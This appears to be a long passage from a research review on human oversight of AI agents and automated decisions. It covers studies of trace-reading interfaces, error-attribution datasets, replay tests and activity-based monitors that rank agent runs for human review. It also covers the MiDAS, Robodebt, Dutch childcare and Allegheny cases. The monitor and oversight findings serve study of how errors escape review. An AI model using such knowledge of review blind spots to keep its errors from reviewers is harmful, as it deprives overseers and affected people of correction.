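Some experiments with new displays had clearly better results. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about ten traces. They used plain text logs for half the questions and diagrams from VibeTrace, a tool the researchers had developed, for the other half. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagrams and 76% with the logs. They took an average of 44 seconds per question with the diagrams, compared with 100 seconds with the logs.

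*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports a similar benefit for mathematical problems. The experiment had 125 participants and compared ordinary step-by-step text with three interactive displays of a language model's solution. The interactive displays significantly improved performance. They also made people slightly faster, averaging 57.9 seconds with a display that arranged the steps as a graph and 64.7 seconds with plain text.

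The results may differ from those for Magentic-UI because participants had different tasks. In VibeTrace, they chose from possible answers to questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. People who used Magentic-UI had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong. Review on request is more like the VibeTrace task, since the applicant may already have identified the error in their letter, while review before the decision is more like the Magentic-UI task.

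Clearer presentation may help less when the evidence is not on the screen. A reader can often check a mathematical solution using only the problem and the steps shown, so arranging those steps more clearly makes checking easier. A reviewer checking the loan chain would still need the payslip, which a clearer diagram would not supply.

### Errors that leave no line in the trace

Missing steps are particularly hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted different kinds of errors in a language model's written reasoning and asked people to judge it. Participants missed the error and still relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of cases where the reasoning left something out, compared with 14.5% of cases with a contradiction. The researchers think readers may have filled in the missing part without noticing. Hasty answers do not seem to explain the result, because detection rates stayed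 about the same when the researchers excluded the fastest responses.

The failure to read the recipes in the Magentic-UI experiment was an omission of this kind. A loan trace has a similar omission if it records a match on name and birth date but no comparison of addresses. An employee who knows that lenders normally compare addresses might assume the software did so.

The specification in the Magentic-UI studies could reveal some omissions. Its final version had separate symbols for requirements that the agent had met, those that the evidence contradicted, and those for which the agent had found no information. But the researchers had written the requirements and assumptions by hand, and a lender with thousands of files would need software to do it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether eight language models could identify which of an agent's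 decisions a user should verify. On examples from real coding sessions, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, even with a method designed to organise the evidence. A lender's automatically generated list of assumptions might therefore omit the one that mattered, and an employee who had checked everything on the list would have little reason to look further.

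## How specialists find errors in recorded agent runs

Participants in the experiments above usually spent about ten minutes or less on each piece of an agent's work. Researchers who build test data for debugging tools give trained annotators far longer to read the whole record of a run and mark where it went wrong. Their work gives an idea of how much time careful review takes and how reliable its results are.

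Most specialists who review recorded agent runs already know that the run failed and only have to find where, so their success at locating faults does not show how often they would detect a failure without that knowledge.

### Half an hour or more per trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 148 traces from agents that searched the web to answer questions or repaired software faults. Four hired annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through each trace in order and marked every error they saw, 841 in all. This took about 30 minutes for a search trace and 40 for a coding trace. Machine learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds, which brought the total to between 110 and 120 minutes per trace. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 loan refusals with traces of similar size would take more than 1,800 hours, roughly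 a working year for one employee.

Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement because the reviewers changed the labels of only 5% to 6% of spans. A span is one recorded unit of activity, such as a call to a language model or a tool. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who corrects existing labels may be influenced by them, and 71% of the spans contained no error. The reviewers made roughly one revision for every five faulty spans.

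The annotators also did not check anything outside the trace. They could catch an agent that misquoted a web page if the trace contained the page's text, but not an agent that relied on a page with false information. They would have missed a misread payslip unless the trace included an image of it.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had their annotators check sources outside the recorded runs. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together. If an agent had browsed the web for a fact and not found it, the annotators visited the same websites to see whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Three specialists in AI agents spent a total of 84 hours on the dataset, or about 27 minutes per run.

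For each run, the specialists named one responsible agent and one "decisive" step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with later steps adjusting to the change. They had to imagine the correction and judge what would have followed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until all three agreed, though the labels they agreed on could still be wrong.

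### Disagreement about where the error began

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what happens before such discussions. For *LongRCA Bench*, they collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, which 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science annotated. The students trained on 100 runs, knew how each run had ended, and had factual summaries from a language model to help them navigate. For 294 runs, at least two students worked independently.

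| Comparison of two students' labels | Share of 310 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same agent role responsible | 66.1% |
| Exactly the same step | 40.3% |
| Steps no more than five apart | 50.3% |
| Steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

When two students chose different steps, the steps were usually far apart, which suggests that the students had different errors in mind or disagreed about which error mattered. Two experts settled the disagreements. The team reviewed 1,200 runs and dropped 60 of them because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support.

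One run in the dataset closely resembles the misread payslip. An agent planning a trip recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. Later steps built an itinerary on the wrong total, and a check near the end corrected the budget for food and activities but not the lodging figure. The reference label is step 73, where the agent first made this mistake. An annotator who chose the check near the end would have found a real weakness in the process, but not the step that introduced the error.

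The step a reviewer identifies as the error also depends on what the reviewer is asked to find. When Wang and colleagues had a language model look for the earliest deviation that led to failure, it chose a step before the one humans had labeled in 37 of 88 Who&When runs. The human labels may still be correct, because the earliest deviation may not be the step whose correction would have saved the run.

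A plain text search of the same dataset found that in 26 of the 58 runs from a hand-built system called Magentic-One, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Naming one agent and one step is not enough to describe this failure. In most of these runs, the human labelers blamed a different agent. That agent may well have made a serious mistake earlier, but a developer who read only the label would not learn about the crash.

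Identifying the step that caused an error matters less to a loan applicant than to the lender. An employee who learns that €1,350 is wrong can approve the loan without knowing which step produced the figure. The lender needs to know the step to repair the software, find other applicants whose payslips it misread, and determine whether a credit agency has to correct its records.

### Errors with a known location

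Researchers can avoid disputes about which step contains the error by inserting the error themselves. The Who&When Pro dataset was built this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators added an error at a chosen step of a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed. The dataset has 12,326 such runs, but they average only 7.5 steps by *LongRCA Bench*'s count.

Planted errors can leave clues that natural ones do not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the data, the agent recorded no reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with recorded reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, even without understanding the task. A lender that plants errors to test its employees could leave similar clues, for instance if altered pay figures were formatted slightly differently from real ones.

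### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay tests a diagnosis by experiment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used a simulated online shop in which agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The procedure has four stages:

1. The software restores the shop to its exact state before the suspected step.
2. It carries out a replacement action instead of the agent's own.
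3. The same agent continues without further help, and a program checks the final state of the shop.
4. The software repeats all this with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

The placebo, a rerun that keeps the error, is necessary because an agent may do better on a second attempt by chance. Each version runs five times, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. Suppose a lending agent misreads €3,150 as €1,350. It reaches the right decision in all five runs when someone corrects the figure, and in one of five when the error stays. The correction therefore scores 80 percentage points rather than 100.

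A successful replay proves that changing a step would have helped, but not that the error began there. In the loan chain, correcting the extracted figure leads to approval, but so does correcting the income estimate one step later, even though the income step had worked properly. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an intervention can work at a step other than the earliest cause. For a replay to succeed, someone also has to supply the right replacement.

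Many real systems are hard to restore to an earlier state. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact replays for 70 of 94 coding runs. The other 24 printed values that changed every time, such as random tokens, and in half of them the first mismatch appeared by step 17. A lender would face further obstacles, because credit files change from week to week and it cannot unsend a refusal letter.

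Some failures have no faulty step to find. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of customer service agents. In each run, they looked for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result, and they found one in only 66 runs (11%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, often by handing the customer to a human.

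For runs like these, researchers by convention label the point where the agent gave up as the error, and that point is usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time in the datasets they studied. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. High scores for locating errors can thus reflect how researchers wrote the labels.

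### How well AI models locate errors

In 2025, language models were poor at finding errors in recorded agent runs. The best method tested in Who&When found the decisive step in 14.2% of runs, and the best model on TRAIL correctly identified both the location and the type of error only 11% of the time. Newer results are better but depend heavily on run length and method.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, five existing methods found the exact step with the error in 30% to 36% of Who&When runs, but in only 3% to 13% of the much longer LongRCA runs. A new method from the LongRCA team reached 24.1%, or 37.4% if an answer within five steps counted as correct. It retrieves suspicious passages, then checks whether the error was already in the instructions the agent received. The gap between the datasets may reflect their different tasks as well as the length of their runs. Students who labelled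 the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, so some of the models' answers that were counted as wrong may be defensible.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, where they tested their own company's software on TRAIL. The software has a model assess each span separately instead of reading the whole trace at once.

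| Share of spans flagged by GPT-5.4 that the human annotators had also marked | Search traces | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace in one pass | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| One span at a time | 82.3% | 86.0% |

The comparison is a good argument for checking long records in small parts. However, the measure is only the share of flags that were justified. A system that flagged one obvious error per trace and missed five others could score 100%, so the scores are not detection rates. The reference answers also come from TRAIL's annotators, who did not look outside the trace.

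Canale and Soulis used replay instead of human labels. They gave 13 recent models the full records of 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and asked for one replacement action per run. They told the models that each run had failed, but not why. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Every model failed to repair the same five runs.

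The same models did worse when they had to intervene during a run. In a second test, five of them followed 87 runs, including 25 that would have succeeded, and could replace one action before it took irreversible effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the weakest of the five at live supervision, where it scored 14.5 points lower than it had when diagnosing the same runs. Explaining a known failure and noticing an unknown one seem to be partly separate skills in models, as they may be in people.

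Naagarajan and Streif found an even greater weakness when they asked a smaller model, Mistral-24B, whether each customer service run had succeeded. It called 99% of the runs failures, and its stated probabilities did not separate failures from successes, because both can end with a polite message. In work on repairing coding agents, *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure much more reliably than the step where it occurred. An assistant might correctly tell a reviewer that the software misread a document but point to the wrong document.

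### Whether an AI assistant helps a person

In all these tests the models worked alone, so the scores do not show whether a person would find more errors with their help. Sun and colleagues describe five research tasks in which a person could use their method to review an agent's decisions, but five illustrative cases are too few to measure a benefit. The experiment on default judgments is more encouraging because people caught most of an assistant's wrong recommendations, but they were checking legal requirements against a case file, not searching a trace.

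An assistant that suggests where the error is saves a reviewer much time only if it is often right. Suppose she needs 30 minutes to find a faulty step alone and five minutes to check a suggested one. If the suggestion is right 24% of the time, she needs 5 + 0.76 × 30 = 27.8 minutes on average, hardly less than without the assistant. At 80%, she needs 11 minutes. Both figures assume that she recognises a wrong suggestion. If she tends to accept the assistant's suggestions, she will finish sooner but blame the wrong step more often.

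### What developers check and skip

Annotators can spend half an hour on a trace because someone pays them to study it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise the agents they use for their own work. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers deliberately chose experienced users because they expected less experienced people to struggle more.

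The developers did much of their oversight before there was any trace to read. They configured what an agent could do before giving it a task, and worked out a plan with it. They also watched some runs live and reviewed finished work. A lender could similarly prevent some errors by forbidding its agent to estimate income from a single document, which would help more applicants than carefully reading each trace afterwards.

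The developers found finished code difficult to review, and they took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which draws on the same study, the developers also took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They became distant from code they had not written, and then had trouble fixing even simple problems in it. Even an experienced developer could rely too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

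Relying on tests as a shortcut is risky because they catch only what someone thought to test. Sun and colleagues built 500 small software changes that altered documented behaviour while every existing test still passed. One replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what a score measures.

The interviews are good evidence of which shortcuts people take, but they cannot show how many errors people miss by taking them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. Shortcuts may be sensible for a developer who can fix a fault later, but a loan applicant has less reason to accept them.

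### The argument that agents push people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that these habits are a predictable result of how companies design and use agents. Agents produce more text, plans and actions than anyone can follow, and they interrupt people with requests for approval. After many harmless requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skills they need to recognise a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued in 1983 that the more a system automates, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when they have to take over.

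The position paper also warns that if developers train new agents on people's reactions to old ones, careless approvals may teach the new agents that poor work is acceptable. The paper does not measure whether this feedback loop occurs. Its evidence from developers is not independent of the interview study, since Samir Passi is an author of both.

Some of the paper's remedies focus on the reviewers rather than the interface. Employers could rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue and have them keep doing some of the work by hand. An employee who assesses a few loan applications a week from the original documents would remember what a normal payslip looks like, although the lender would have to pay for slower work.

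### Reserving review for the steps that matter

The natural reply is that people could examine only consequential steps, such as payments or refusals, and give those their full attention instead of approving everything. This is compatible with the paper's call for friction at strategic points.

Even a strict definition of "consequential" can leave reviewers with many actions to check. In the simulated shop, live supervisors had to decide only about irreversible actions, such as refunds, cancellations and emails, but this still meant an average of 17 decisions per run, and up to 38. At that average, a person supervising 20 runs a day would face 340 requests, enough to bring back the fatigue that selective review should prevent.

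A rule based on consequences would also send the reviewer to the refusal, not to the routine step that read the payslip. She would catch the mistake at the refusal only if the rule also required her to check the decision's main inputs against their sources.

Software could choose the steps by their content. Sun and colleagues' examples from real coding sessions come from decisions that a user later objected to. This is a reasonable way to learn what people care about, but it leaves out bad decisions that no user noticed, where a reviewer would add most.

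### How many cases a person would have to review

Another form of selective review ranks whole runs by how suspicious they look. Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that compares the internal activity of an agent's language model with its activity during successful runs. Given a randomly chosen failed run and a randomly chosen successful one, the monitor rates the failed run as more suspicious 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review, because most of its alarms will be false when failures are rare.

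Their figure can be used to estimate the work involved. If a lender's monitor ranked refusals equally well, and its scores for wrong and correct refusals followed normal curves with the same spread, its d′ would be about 1.13. The table uses this value for 1,000 refusals, 20 of them wrong, and an employee who detects 60% of the errors in the files she reads.

| Errors in the files she reads | Files she must read | Errors she finds |
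|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 138 | 6 |
| 15 of 20 | 334 | 9 |
| 18 of 20 | 569 | about 11 |
| 20 of 20 | 1,000 | 12 |

By reading the most suspicious 14% of files, the reviewer finds half the errors she would find by reading them all. After that, each further error takes much longer to find. Ranking the files also cannot make up for weak detection. If the lender wanted no more than five wrong refusals to remain, she would have to find 15. At a detection rate of 60%, she could not do that even by reading all 1,000 files. At 90%, she would have to read about 445.

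These numbers are probably too favourable for misread payslips. Software that misreads a figure may otherwise behave normally, leaving little for the monitor to detect. When Naagarajan and Streif looked only at runs in which no tool had reported an error, the monitor ranked the failed run higher only 62.4% of the time. On the same assumptions, the employee would have to read about 800 of the 1,000 files to reach 18 of the 20 errors, compared with 900 if she picked files at random.

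## What happened in deployed systems

People who review automated decisions in a public office have a workload, a manager and rules about what they may change. Inquiries, court cases and official reviews give some idea of how they perform under those conditions. The records on four government systems are especially useful. Michigan's MiDAS accused unemployed people of benefit fraud, and Australia's Robodebt demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments. A model at the Dutch tax authorities flagged applications for childcare benefit, and a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scored reports of possible child abuse.

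| System | Steps | Where people stood | What they could see | Error that got through | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Compare wages with claims, send a questionnaire, decide, notify, collect | At some stages of some cases | The case file, often with averaged wages | Averaged wages and unanswered letters counted as fraud | Claimants who appealed or sued, state auditors, the US Department of Labor |
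| Robodebt | Match tax and benefit records, average the income, calculate a debt, collect | Mostly outside the chain | Little before a recipient objected | Annual income spread evenly over the year | Officials before the launch, later tribunals |
| Dutch risk model | Score applications, flag the riskiest, check them by hand | After the flag | The application, but not the reason for the flag | Citizenship counted towards the risk score | Outside investigators |
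| Allegheny tool | Query databases, score each child, show the highest score, decide | Before every decision in the study | The call, the county's records and the score | Some inputs wrongly set to zero | Unnamed; the county disclosed the fault |

### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps of the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) when it refused to dismiss a claim against two companies that had helped the state build and manage the system. The court ruled before any trial, so some of the facts were still in dispute.

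The software compared employer-reported wages with the weeks for which people had claimed benefit. If they conflicted, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People with online accounts had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14. If someone missed the deadline, the agency's rules led to a finding of deliberate fraud. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The software then billed her for the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she neither appealed nor paid, it intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency then took money from her wages.

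Fraud requires intent, but the program had no way to assess it. The questionnaire helped little, because it did not describe the allegation or warn that silence would count as fraud.

Staff could carry out every stage except producing the questionnaire. The system displayed an employee's name beside each stage, or the word "batch" if the software had acted. Even with this record, people disagreed about who had decided a case. An agency witness concluded that an examiner had found a claimant named Kristen Mendyk guilty of fraud. But "batch" appeared beside the last changes in her file, which happened within seconds of one another between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in answers that Pak had written by hand two years earlier and opened the fraud cases. The software closed them about four hours later.

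More human involvement might not have changed the results, because staff applied the same rules as the software. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appear beside every relevant entry except one. She said she had moved and never received the questionnaire. The file showed that the post office had returned a letter sent to her old address as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but it did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it issued another fraud finding. She won a late appeal in 2017.

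An examiner who followed the rules could therefore read such a file carefully and still reach the wrong result. The European guidance on meaningful review expects a reviewer to have the authority to depart from the output, and she would lack it. She might have noticed the returned letter, but she would also have needed permission to treat it as an explanation for the claimant's silence.

### The error rates with and without staff

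The state later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of those examined by then were wrong. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), a trade-union newspaper article from Michigan Building Trades, gave the counts as 20,965 out of 22,427.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives final figures for 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed.

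| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software started the case and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The reversal rate was about half as high where an investigator took part, but the state did not assign cases to the two groups at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Many software-only cases may have involved people who never answered. If so, some of the difference came from hearing the claimant's side rather than from the investigator's reading of the file. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had found that same kind of hearing missing at Uber.

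The 44% is also hard to convert into a detection rate because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, which left out everyone the investigators cleared. Suppose investigators received 100 flagged cases, of which 85 were wrong, as in the software-only group. If they cleared 73 of the 85 and none of the real fraud, 12 wrong findings and 15 correct ones would remain. The reversal rate would be 44%, and the detection rate 86%. But if only 44 of the 100 cases were wrong, investigators could have confirmed all 100 and produced the same reversal rate, so the state's numbers are consistent with investigators catching most of the errors or none of them.

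In most of the reversed cases, people had still received benefits to which they were not entitled, but they had not intended to commit fraud. An investigator who confirmed such a case may have been right that the person was overpaid but wrong that they intended fraud.

### Why investigators passed the averaged wages

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was about halfway through reviewing the fraud determinations that had involved staff when it published its reasons for reversing some of them. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

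| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% |

Employers reported wages by quarter, but benefits depended on what a person earned each week. If someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job, averaging her wages over the quarter would show her earning $500 every week, including the weeks when she correctly reported no pay. Each later step would treat those accurate reports as false.

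In the agency's records, for example, a claimant named Khadija Cole had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014. The software calculated that the agency had overpaid her exactly $362 each week, and with penalties, the agency demanded $24,530. An attentive examiner might have questioned the identical wages, but such wages are possible, and only a weekly breakdown from the employer could have settled the question.

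Averaging accounted for about a third of the cases reviewed by May 2017. Without those reversals, the reversal rate for cases with staff involvement would have been 13% instead of 47.5%. Most of the wrong findings therefore came from a calculation that agency policy permitted, not from something an examiner overlooked. The consulting firm CSG had recommended averaging when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, though some of that reluctance may have been a useful safeguard.

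The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. From then on, the agency reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. Some of the people it cleared may have worked in the weeks they claimed. The 72% figure measures how often the evidence was inadequate, and the share of false accusations may be lower.

Individual appeals corrected relatively few findings. The agency counted 4,955 cases that people had resolved through appeals and 62,784 cases without an appeal, so appeals resolved about 7% of the total. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the 30-day deadline, and the notices did not explain why the agency thought they had acted deliberately. FOX 17 (2016), reporting on a state audit, said the backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

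The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, but an employee who applies the same averaging rule could repeat the error. In 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In federal court, the agency's supervisors won because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (Justia, 2023, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

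### The same calculation in Australia

Robodebt made a similar mistake over a longer period. The scheme checked for welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits.

In this invented example, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and correctly reports no income for the next 13. His benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus half of any income above A$100.

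| | What happened in the second half of the year | What averaging produced |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The tax record and the division by 26 are both correct, but the man owes nothing. The benefit depends on when he earned the money, which an annual total doesn't show. A reviewer would need his payslips to find the error.

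Before Robodebt, when Australia matched welfare and tax records and found a discrepancy, an employee examined the file. Robodebt removed much of that work and left recipients to correct the figures, which could be difficult for someone who no longer had payslips from five years earlier. If recipients did not respond, the government could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds. Michigan treated people who did not respond in the same way, although Robodebt could demand repayment without accusing anyone of fraud.

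The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's criticism that the automation consisted of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". When the average did not fit a person's work pattern, the program had no other procedure to use.

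LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services repeatedly warned in early 2015, before the scheme began, that the plan would need a change in the law. The minister signed a document that mentioned this possibility. The proposal that later reached the Cabinet did not disclose the income averaging, and the Commission found the proposal misleading. The people who approved the scheme were also reviewers in a sense, and the record they had was incomplete.

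Tribunals found the error again when recipients challenged their debts. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Requesting a review seems to have worked for those people. But a tribunal decision about one debt did not change the calculation for anyone else, and most recipients had no reason to know about it.

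Mortgage Business reports that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Even 4,000 successful challenges would have helped only about 1% of them. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism at the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop basing debts solely on income averaging.

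Albanese's statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". That finding can't be used as a factual error rate, because some recipients may have owed money that the government could have established lawfully from their payslips.

The Commission recommended a clear route to review and plain-language information about automated decisions. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission also wanted independent experts to be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. For this error, reading the rules would have been far more efficient than reviewing individual files, because an expert who saw "divide annual income by 26" could predict which recipients it would harm without opening any case files.

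### Flags without reasons in the Netherlands

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Officials then examined the flagged applications by hand, but they had too little information because they were not told why the model had flagged them.

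An official in this position cannot check whether the flag is justified. Suppose the model flags one application because the parent claims more hours of childcare than the nursery recorded, and another because the parent is not a Dutch citizen. If the official knew the reasons, she could compare the hours in the first application with the nursery's records and see that the second contained no specific discrepancy. Without the reasons, she sees only that both are labelled "high risk". She has to look for a fault in each family's paperwork, and may then take a missing signature as confirmation that the flag was right.

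The second reason in this example resembles a category in the real model. Amnesty's researchers found that the model included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews.nl (2021). An official handling one application at a time would have had trouble noticing the category's effect.

Manual checks can even make such a model look accurate. Suppose 10% of applications from both citizens and non-citizens contain a small mistake that an official would find by looking closely. The model flags 50 of 1,000 applications from citizens and 200 of 1,000 from non-citizens. Officials find five mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second, so non-citizens seem four times as likely to make mistakes, although the true rate is the same. Officials would discover that the rates are equal only if they also checked unflagged applications.

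Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, mostly from low-income families, and that ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The scandal brought down the government. The number of false accusations does not measure how many wrong flags officials missed, because a flag only started an examination, and officials and the rules they applied also contributed to what happened afterwards.

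Better explanations might not have been enough, since the professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a visibly biased system as closely as a fair one. The Netherlands has not settled whether to use such profiling at all. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

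### A screening tool that showed wrong scores

The Allegheny staff had no explanation of the scores either, but they did much better. When someone calls the county's child welfare hotline, a call worker decides whether to send the report for investigation. The worker has heard the allegation and can search the county's records on the family, which contain hundreds of items. In August 2016 the county also gave call workers a score from 1 to 20.

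The tool calculated two scores for each child, one for the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home and one for the risk of another report. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the family. If a removal score was 18 or more, the screen displayed the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with her supervisor's approval.

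It later emerged that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, an upstream error like the misread payslip. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did until December 2017. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

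| What the screen showed | Sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory screen-in", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" that the recalculated score did not justify | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers sent about the same share for investigation regardless of the score shown, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is the strongest field evidence that reviewers can catch the effects of an upstream error, because trained staff were making real decisions and nobody had told them to look for mistakes.

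The follow-up visits support this. After a report goes to investigation, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. When workers ignored the score, they had apparently done so because they recognised families who needed help, rather than at random.

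Workers were less successful when the error exaggerated the risk. They investigated 57% of the families with an unjustified mandatory label, as the table shows, and declined to investigate the other 43%. The 43% can't be read as a detection rate, because they also declined 34% of all families with the label. Their d′, or ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones, works out at only about 0.2 to 0.5 unless more than half the labels were unjustified. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, the same calculation gives about 0.8 for recognising families whose displayed score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference for exaggerated scores only at the very top of the scale.

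These values need careful interpretation, because workers who went against a correct score were not necessarily mistaken. The score was one of several considerations, and a worker might reasonably decide against an investigation because the county had just completed one.

### Avoiding an error without finding it

The call workers compensated for many wrong scores, but there is no sign that they discovered the faulty queries. A worker who heard a disturbing call could send it for investigation despite a score of 12 without suspecting that the score should have been 19. Her decision would have protected the child, but the faulty queries would still have put false zeros into the next family's score.

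De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions contributed to the result. The most plausible is that workers had information from outside the tool. The county's records still contained a family's correct history even when the query returned zero, and the caller was another source. In Michigan, by contrast, an examiner who looked at a claimant's weekly wages often saw the average the system had calculated. The Allegheny workers had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a report without a score. The study could not establish whether people hired later would do as well.

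The lack of an explanation may have had some advantages here. If the screen had listed the inputs, a worker might have noticed that "previous reports: 0" was false, but De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider that workers might have trusted the list and stopped reading the original records. The experiments on overreliance make both outcomes plausible, and the Allegheny data cannot show which would have occurred.

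Allegheny's call workers often departed from the tool even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. CSG had suggested a similar arrangement in Michigan, where a manager would have to approve any examiner's departure from the software's recommendation. The requirement in Allegheny probably discouraged some workers. Among families whose recalculated score justified the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards. The published figures include only departures that a supervisor allowed, so call workers may have recognised more unjustified labels than the 43% figure indicates.

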